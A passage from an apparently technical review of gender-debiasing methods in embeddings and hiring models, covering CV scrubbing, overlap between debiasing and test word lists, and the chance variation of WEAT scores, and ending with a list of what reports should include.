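Scrubbing narrowed the gap much more than adversarial training did. It also raised the average share of the best applicants found from 71% to 78%, although the error in the last column got worse. That error is measured against biased scores, so a fairer network can look less accurate. Most real employers have only past decisions to compare with, so they could easily reject the better system.

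Scrubbing removed only some of the gender information. A classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from the CVs fell from 99.5% to 80.2%, still far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Neither study tests whether debiasing preserves factual gender information. That omission is reasonable for ranking applicants, but a general search engine needs the test because it has to handle queries such as "ovarian cancer". No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured both stereotypes and factual gender information, before and after debiasing, in a current text-embedding model for search or hiring.

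### Overlap between word lists

A test overstates the effect of debiasing if it includes words used for debiasing. Suppose a test has 40 words, each with a gender gap of 0.20, and 30 of them were also used for debiasing. The method cuts the gap to 0 for those 30 words but only to 0.16 for the other 10. The average gap falls to 0.04, an 80% reduction, but the gap for words not used for debiasing falls by only 20%.

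Overlap between the words used for debiasing and those used for testing is common even in careful work. In the OSCaR experiment, it mainly affected hard debiasing and INLP. Dev and colleagues kept OSCaR's own lists separate from the tests, except for one version of WEAT* that uses *he* and *she*, so overlap can't explain why OSCaR did well.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues built their debiasing lists of 200 to 400 words by adding similar words to those in WEAT. WEAT then measured some of the same words that the debiasing had moved, but its scores still didn't correlate with bias in the applications. Katô and Miyao changed the embeddings using expanded versions of the occupation and pronoun lists from WinoBias, and measured the result with the original lists. Their correlations of up to 0.91 therefore come from a case where the debiasing, the embedding score and the application all involve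 the same words. The correlation could be lower for occupations outside those lists.

When researchers split words between debiasing and testing, closely related words belong in the same part, since *herself* is a weak test of a method trained on *she*. If overlap is unavoidable, separate scores for the shared and unshared words will show how much it affects the results.

### Chance variation

WEAT scores for random word sets had a standard deviation of 0.33 in the test by Dev and colleagues. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 95% of random tests will score between −0.65 and 0.65. GloVe's score of 0.535 for work and home before debiasing falls inside this range, so it was weak evidence of a stereotype.

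The variation depends on the number of words. Suppose we split 2*n* words at random into two groups of *n*. If the words' associations have a standard deviation of *σ*, the difference between the two group averages has a standard deviation of 2*σ*/√(2*n* − 1). WEAT divides the difference by *σ*, so

$$\text{standard deviation of WEAT} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2n - 1}}$$

This gives 0.52 for groups of 8 words, 0.33 for groups of 19 and 0.14 for groups of 100. Many WEAT tests use about eight words per group, so their scores can be even less reliable than those from groups of 19.

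Comparing an embedding before and after debiasing is less noisy because the words stay the same, but the result may not apply to other words. Repeating the comparison with many random selections from a longer word list would show how much the result depends on the words chosen.

When tests of applications use few cases, a change in percentage can also come from only one or two of them. The percentages that Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys report fit a group of 49 men and 51 women among the 100 best applicants. Adding adversarial training to scrubbing narrowed the gap between men and women from 15.1 to 11.1 points, which, with groups of that size, amounts to finding one fewer man and one more woman. Switching off ten neurons in Llama reduced the share of prompts where the stereotyped answer came first from 78.75% to 77.5%. Those figures fit a set of 80 prompts, so the change is a single prompt.

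### What to report

A report on the trade-off between removing stereotypes and keeping factual gender should state:

- **The scores for stereotypes and for factual gender, before and after.** In Llama, the fall in stereotyped answers hid a loss of 11.6 points on factual ones.
- **Which answers became more likely.** The stereotyped answers in Llama gave way to neutral words, and the balance between the two genders hardly changed.
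- **The bias of the application itself.** Hard debiasing raised the occupation classifier's gap from 0.091 to 0.119.
- **What information the application needs.** Strong debiasing worked for that classifier because it didn't have to distinguish *he* from *she*.
- **Where the correct answers come from.** Scrubbing CVs looked like a loss of accuracy when the comparison was with biased scores.
- **The languages tested.** E5 (base) had a perfect top-ten overlap in English and only 0.20 in French.
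- **Any words shared by the debiasing method and the test.** In the example above, overlap turned a 20% reduction into an apparent 80%.
- **The number of test items and the variation expected by chance.** Random word sets gave WEAT scores with a standard deviation of 0.33.
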